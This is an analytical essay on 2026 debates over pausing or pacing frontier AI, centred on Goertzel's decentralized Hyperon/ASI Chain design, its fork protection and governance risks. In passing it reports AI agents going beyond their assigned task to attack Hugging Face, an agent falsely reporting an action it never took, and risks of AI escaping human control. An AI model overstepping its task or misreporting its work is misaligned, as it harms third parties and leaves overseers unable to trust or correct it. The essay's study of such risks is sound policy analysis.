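In the summer of 2026, while crypto networks were training models years behind the frontier, frontier companies began to discuss slowing down. In June Anthropic argued for keeping "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It feared that AI systems that build their own successors could pass on small faults, and that people would understand each new version less until they lost control. A pause would work only if well-funded labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could check on one another, so Anthropic wanted to prepare ways to do so in advance. It cited arms-control treaties as a model but conceded that these had taken decades to build.

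OpenAI agreed that AI was speeding up AI research but did not propose slowing down. It wanted a federal framework for frontier AI, with a stronger government safety institute that could use classified intelligence and secure computers. The institute would test models but could not approve or block them. OpenAI also wanted the United States to keep its lead and to make defences improve faster than attacks. Goertzel quoted both companies in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* and rejected both plans.

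Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had recently gone beyond their assigned task and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He warned that more capable agents of this kind might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months.

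Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, and companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Later, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, but he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported his view that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public instead. Musk's version would leave the best systems with the companies that built them, which is what advocates of decentralized AGI want to prevent.

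Governments were less receptive. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected the calls, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Andreessen and Sacks had made much the same accusation on behalf of American startups. The newspaper had some grounds for its accusation, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

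### What Goertzel wanted to prevent

Goertzel published his essay between June, when the documents he was answering came out, and late August, so he was not replying to Amodei's September plan. He accused each company of treating one factor as if it alone determined the outcome. In his view, Anthropic thought mainly about speed and OpenAI about who leads, but the effect of either depends on deeper conditions.

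He also argued that inspectors could check a pause only if AGI required large training runs on computers they could find, and he expected to build AGI without such runs. A pause would also require poorer countries to give up a technology that was making them richer, which nuclear weapons had never done. He thought OpenAI's promise to favour defence was weak because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it, and because customers, including the military, decide how to use it. He expected rivals to match any American lead within months.

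The objection about retraining is weaker against OpenAI's best models, whose weights are private, than against open models. It also applies to Goertzel's own code, which is public.

Goertzel's target was more modest than "alignment". He complained that people use the word both for a system that wants what they want and for one that never destroys or gravely harms them, whatever else it wants. He called the absence of such harm "acatastrophe" and argued that survival requires nothing more. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10–20% and has suggested giving machines "maternal instincts", though he does not know how to do it. Goertzel thought giving machines such instincts was the hardest version of the problem.

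A lower target is still hard to reach, because a system must respect the limit every time, including after it rewrites its own code. Goertzel accepted that any design needs somebody to define, verify and enforce the limit.

### Seven conditions

Goertzel's candidate is Hyperon, the successor to his OpenCog software. It combines neural networks, logical reasoning and a kind of evolution in which the software writes variants of a program, tests them and keeps the best. These parts share a store of linked facts called the AtomSpace. ASI Chain, a blockchain that his colleagues are developing, would coordinate the machines without a central owner. He judged this design against seven conditions he called "hinges".

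| Condition | The question | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon on ASI Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant computers that governments can find and watch? | No. It would run on many ordinary machines, so nobody could enforce a pause |
| Observability | Can people see what the system is doing and whether it has changed? | Largely. They could read its reasoning steps, its facts and the programs it writes |
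| Takeoff | Does self-improvement happen gradually or in a leap? | He does not know, but people could follow its small, readable changes |
| Forkability | Can someone run a copy alone, for their own purposes? | They could copy the code, but the copy would lose the live network's shared knowledge and cooperation |
| Lead-scaling | Does a large network stay ahead of a small breakaway group? | Yes. Each new participant would enrich the shared picture of the world |
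| Offence–defence | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | It varies by field. Thousands of observers could find and fix faults together |
| Stewardship | Do the people in charge want what is good for everyone, and are they competent? | A blend of participants would come closer than a company seeking profit or a state seeking dominance |

Goertzel arranged the conditions as a decision tree. If AGI needs giant computers, governments can restrict it or let it spread. If it can run anywhere, it will spread, and the next question is whether people can run their own copies outside the shared network. If they can, everyone is exposed to the worst person who does so, and otherwise everyone depends on whoever governs the network.

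### Does AGI need giant data centres?

Goertzel's case against a pause depends on AGI running without giant data centres, and he gives a technical reason why it could. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, in which software measures the error in the final output and passes corrections back through every layer. Hyperon's designers prefer predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of its neighbour and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. Distant parts of the network then depend less on one another, so they should be easier to place on separate machines.

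Nobody has shown that this works at the scale of a frontier model. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 episode of Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, Goertzel told Shapira that academics had explored alternatives to backpropagation for some time without scaling them up. His team's latest system, OmegaClaw, is an assistant that remembers its past dealings with a user and can rewrite its own code. Goertzel found it strikingly different from other assistants but said its strengths did not necessarily show up in benchmarks.

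OmegaClaw also relies on standard large language models for much of its ability, and companies train the best of those in large data centres. Goertzel thought that reaching human-level AGI would probably require replacing or improving the language models too. His system therefore still depends on the chokepoint, although no government could recall an open model that his team had already downloaded.

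If AGI needs giant data centres, Goertzel's first step fails. Governments could locate the buildings, measure their power use and stop large training runs, so pausing would become a political choice. For now, evidence from the crypto networks favours the view that AGI needs such data centres, since the networks' largest runs used a tiny fraction of a frontier lab's computing.

Goertzel also treated the chokepoint as something that either exists or doesn't, but it could exist for a few years and then disappear. The first AGI might need a huge cluster and later ones only a laptop. Anthropic asked for the option of a temporary pause, and a three-year chokepoint would allow a pause of one or two years. Goertzel read Anthropic's remark about time as an admission that nobody could build the checks soon enough. But the remark was about treaties that took decades, and an agreement among the few companies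 with enough chips might take much less time. Buterin's scheme for chips that stop working without regular approval was meant to be faster.

If Goertzel is right about ordinary computers, however, Amodei's plan has a serious gap, because evaluators inside a handful of companies would not see a small group elsewhere reach AGI first.

### Watching the system improve

Goertzel has an advantage on observability. A language model's reasons are spread across billions of weights, while a logical system can list its steps, and a person can dispute any of them. The system might record, for example, that a compound blocks an enzyme, that a disease depends on the enzyme, and that the compound therefore has a 60% chance of helping.

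The number of steps limits this advantage. If the system took a million steps a second and a person could check one a second, reviewing one second of its thought would take more than 11 days without a break. People would have to rely on other software to read the steps. The language model inside the system would also be as opaque as before.

Goertzel's own experiments show that readable software can still go wrong. He told Shapira that OmegaClaw sometimes misunderstood what a user wanted and did something else, and that it occasionally changed its own code so badly that it stopped working. His team now makes it try changes on a clone first. A commenter on Goertzel's essay described an AI agent that fluently reported an action it never carried out. A separate check of the actual results caught the error, and the commenter thought such checks mattered more than being able to read the model.

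In his essay, Goertzel said that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, but he gave Shapira a more specific forecast. He expected human-level AGI around 2029 and a massive jump in ability 6 to 12 months later. He thought such a system could become 10 to 100 times more efficient just by rewriting its software. On that timeline, people would have only months to argue about what to do, even if they could read every change.

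Goertzel considered this interval the most dangerous, because people would be trying to use roughly human-level systems for their own ends. He said he had found mathematical reasons to expect a compassionate superintelligence to keep its values as it rewrote itself. He had not been able to prove the same for a barely human-level system, so his argument did not cover the period that worried him most. He had also been unable to convince himself that an initially malicious AGI would become kind.

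Shapira asked Goertzel whether he would speed up or slow down every AI group in the world if he could. Goertzel said he would speed them all up, because he expected his own team to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government. This resembles the reasoning he had criticized in OpenAI, that safety depends on the right people winning. He can answer that nobody would own his AGI. But by his own account, the people who play a major role in creating the network would have a privileged position for a while, and that period might include the whole takeoff.

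### A mind that nobody can copy

In 2012 Goertzel and Joel Pitt had played down the danger that terrorists would copy an open AGI project, arguing that such groups rarely attract good engineers. By 2026 Goertzel regarded copying as the central problem, since someone could download an open model, train away its safeguards and run it privately. He thought a copy of Hyperon would be weaker than the live network, but that answer did not satisfy him. Half a day after finishing the essay, he had a more technical one.

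In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposed protecting Hyperon's inference control, the part that chooses the next step of reasoning. A logical system can always draw thousands of conclusions, most of them useless, and the hard part is picking a good one. Hyperon would learn this skill from its own successes and failures in biology, finance and other fields. He expected the combined lessons to be more useful than the sum of the separate ones, so someone who stole the lessons from one field would get a poor reasoner.

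To stop a thief from taking the whole controller, he would store it through secret sharing, which splits information into parts that reveal nothing individually. The machines would use it through multiparty computation, in which each works only on its own parts. The table is a simplified example with three machines and two secret numbers, 42 and 30. The last two digits of each row's sum are its result.

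| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the first secret | 17 | 80 | 45 | 42 |
| Parts of the second secret | 61 | 25 | 44 | 30 |
| Each machine adds its own two parts | 78 | 5 | 89 | 72 |

The machines have correctly added the two secrets, although none of them had access to 42 or 30. Hyperon would use the same principle for a harder calculation and reveal only its answer, such as which fact to look up next. More elaborate methods need only part of the group, for example any 60 machines out of 100. A thief would then need to control 60 machines, though a saboteur could stop the system by disabling 41.

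Because such calculations are slow, Hyperon would do most of its computing in the ordinary way and protect only this thin layer. More dangerous steps would need approval from more machines. A question that combined biology, chemistry and security might need trusted machines from each field and a vote by the network's governors.

Goertzel stated his aim as a mathematical condition. He wants an attacker with a given budget and time to be unable to use anything stolen, copied or rebuilt to reach the level of performance on dangerous tasks at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe, even when the live network's own capability is far above that level.

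This becomes harder as the network improves. Suppose an attacker can always obtain a tenth of the network's capability. F then stays below θ only until C reaches ten times θ, and Goertzel expects gains of roughly that size within a year of AGI. The network would still be ten times better than the copy, but that would not help much, because a terrorist doesn't need the best AI to make a working weapon. Goertzel made this point himself in Part 1, where he imagined an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network helping a group design a plague.

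The number of people who would have to break away to reach a tenth depends on his lead-scaling condition. The figures below assume that capability rises as a power of the number of equal participants.

| If the number of participants doubles, capability rises | Share of participants a group needs to reach a tenth of the network's capability |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1% |
| 2 times | 10% |
| 4 times | 32% |

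Goertzel's argument depends on something like the bottom row. Distributed training has so far behaved more like the top row, because some of the work is lost when many machines average their results. Sharing knowledge among reasoning programs might scale better than averaging weights, but nobody has measured this on a large Hyperon network.

He acknowledged limits to his method. An attacker could collect the network's answers over a long time and train an imitation on them, which is called distillation. Amodei wants protection against the same technique, so closed companies have this problem too. An attacker could also fill the network with fake members, and one carelessly handled log file could expose the controller. The protection would be weak early on, before the network had learned much worth protecting, and authorized members could still ask for something terrible.

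To deal with some of these problems, Goertzel wants the network to limit and audit queries, look for suspicious patterns and refuse some tasks. These measures are sensible, but they would bring back much of the control that other crypto projects exist to remove. Morpheus, for instance, has a rule against blocking anyone.

His method also conflicts with two of his other conditions. He praised Hyperon because people could inspect its reasoning, but the controller would never exist in readable form. Auditors could check who had approved a step and what resulted, but they could not read the policy behind the choice. And the less computing AGI requires, the more easily a rival could use Hyperon's public code to train a new controller from scratch, without stealing the old one.

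### The weaknesses he concedes

Goertzel named engineered biology first among the weak points in his argument. Defenders can repair hacked computers but cannot recall a released virus, and an attacker needs only a brief advantage in one field. He replied that secrecy at big companies offers no robust protection either, because of spies and reverse engineering. That is true, but a delay can still save lives if people use it to build vaccines and screen DNA orders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up essay published that November, Amodei (2026) stressed that the danger depends on which safeguards developers choose, how they test them and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Nobody could hold back an AGI that had public code and ran on computers everywhere.

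Goertzel also accepted that a rich opponent, such as a state, might rebuild enough of the network's advantage outside it. A state might not need to do that if it could take over the network's governance, a risk he called a live, unsolved engineering problem. He acknowledged that large token holders can capture stake-weighted votes. ASI Chain would therefore give weight to reputation, spread participation and set constitutional limits on what members can decide.

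These safeguards will matter a great deal, because the tokens are cheap compared with frontier AI. When Shapira interviewed Goertzel, all the Alliance's tokens were worth $541 million, so half would have cost about $270 million at that price. Buying so many would push the price up, but a government or a large AI company could still afford it. Nobody could yet test ASI Chain's rules against a determined buyer, because the chain had not launched. Goertzel expected it to launch around the end of 2026.

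He was also starting OpenBGI, an organization with a for-profit and a non-profit arm, which he expected to be the biggest user of SingularityNET's network. Because he founded the network and would also lead its biggest user, it would still be some way from being a collective. He wanted agreements between OpenBGI's two arms that would keep the non-profit from being squashed once they had an AGI, which was how he thought OpenAI should have been set up.

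Goertzel's fork protection makes it even more important who governs the network. People who dislike how a company runs an open model can keep their copy and leave. Members of his network could leave only without the part that made it intelligent, so anyone who captured its governance would control them all. He saw that making copies useless moves the danger from lone defectors to whoever governs the network, but he was relying for safety on good governance, the problem he had done least to solve.

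The "blend" of participants also includes only part of humanity. Goertzel worries about people in poor countries during the shift to AGI, and has asked who would pay a basic income in the Central African Republic. People there who own no tokens and run no machines would have little influence over the network.

Shapira doubted that spreading superhuman AI among many holders would make them balance one another. Goertzel expected superintelligences to merge into a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind, because agents that cooperate can solve more problems than agents that fight. That may be true of agents with similar aims, but an agent with different aims can gain from a fight it expects to win. Goertzel agreed that a mindplex could be malevolent, and his hope depends on people building its first members well.

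Goertzel thought decentralization rules out some failures but allows others, and he rejected an uncoordinated "free-for-all" of open-weight models whose workings nobody can read. This separates him from Andreessen and bayeslord, who had welcomed open weights, and from the token projects that did not mention the risk of AI escaping control among their stated reasons. He told Shapira that he was "more d/acc than e/acc", though he took the "d" to mean "decentralized" and added that bad decentralized things exist.

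### Public ownership and who holds the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders offered a different way to take control of AI away from a few companies. *AI is a Public Resource* (Sanders, 2026) proposed a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock to a public fund, on OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other large AI companies. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported that Altman met Sanders in June, just after Sanders announced the plan.

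The plan would spread ownership widely among Americans, but people in other countries would get no share. Half of Anthropic at its $965 billion valuation comes to about $1,400 for each American. The plan would not by itself settle who trains the models or when to release them.

Goertzel's views on stewardship explain why he would object to government ownership. He argued in Part 1 that a state's final goal is its own dominance, with human welfare second. He told Shapira that he feared Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each controlling an early AGI. Sanders shared part of this worry. When Trump seemed open to government stakes in AI companies, Sanders said he had no great confidence that the president would handle them well, according to Common Dreams.

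Ma (2026) reported that David Sacks also opposed the bill but admitted that it appealed even to some conservatives. Sacks and Goertzel both distrust government as an owner, but Goertzel also distrusts private companies. On the left, Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) called for going further than Sanders and argued that executives who predict mass job losses can hardly call partial nationalization unfair.

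The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders objected in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) that companies might welcome the government as a shareholder, because it would then protect its investment with favourable policies. They preferred taxing energy use and having public bodies build their own AI systems.

A government that owned half of each leading lab would lose money whenever it delayed a release, so public ownership doesn't replace a limit on dangerous development. Sanders did not rely on ownership alone. On 3 September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and again called for a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Decentralization advocates would ask who could enforce such a ban without holding the power they fear. Goertzel's answer, that nobody could, again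 depends on AGI running on ordinary computers.

### Is the danger control or speed?

Guillaume Verdon of e/acc has argued since 2023 that fear of AI gives a few people an excuse to centralize power. Amodei's plan offers some support for this argument. Amodei admitted that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government help. Competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products would normally risk prosecution as a cartel, and here the largest companies would make the agreement.

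One reply from the safety side is that a bad remedy does not make a danger less real. The futurist David Wood, on his site dw2blog, described people who reason that only an autocratic world government could prevent an AGI catastrophe, that such a government would be terrible, and that the risk therefore can't be so bad. He considered the argument flawed. A harsh cancer treatment gives a patient no reason to doubt the diagnosis. Amodei's first step also does not require a world government, since it places evaluators inside a few companies and does not restrict the public's computers.

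Verdon thinks authoritarian control is the more likely danger. This view is more careful than the reasoning Wood described, but without an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, Verdon cannot show how much control would be too much.

Some safety advocates distrust Anthropic for a different reason. Zvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company is racing towards superintelligence to set an example of careful work, which encourages others to race too. He considered even its standards of care badly inadequate. He also noted that Amodei opposed broad federal preemption of state laws, which a company trying to capture a single regulator would have reason to support.

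Crypto projects such as Sentient described the danger of AI as a matter of who controls it, as did crypto-press coverage of the March debate between Buterin and Verdon. On this view, a slowdown would not remove the danger, because a monopoly could still control AI.

The safety side answers that speed affects control, because if each model helps build the next before anyone has understood it, neither a company's board nor a network's token holders are in charge. Goertzel accepts much of this. He told Shapira that he feared an arms race in which rival countries' AGIs had to modify themselves faster than each other, and he hoped a well-built AGI would not upgrade itself at the maximum speed. Spreading ownership more widely would not remove the pressure to move fast, and could increase it by adding competitors.

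A slowdown, in turn, does nothing by itself to spread power. Amodei's limits would give rivals time to catch up only if they applied to the leading developers but not to smaller ones. If the leaders kept improving their models in private and only delayed their release, as Musk suggested, the public would fall further behind.
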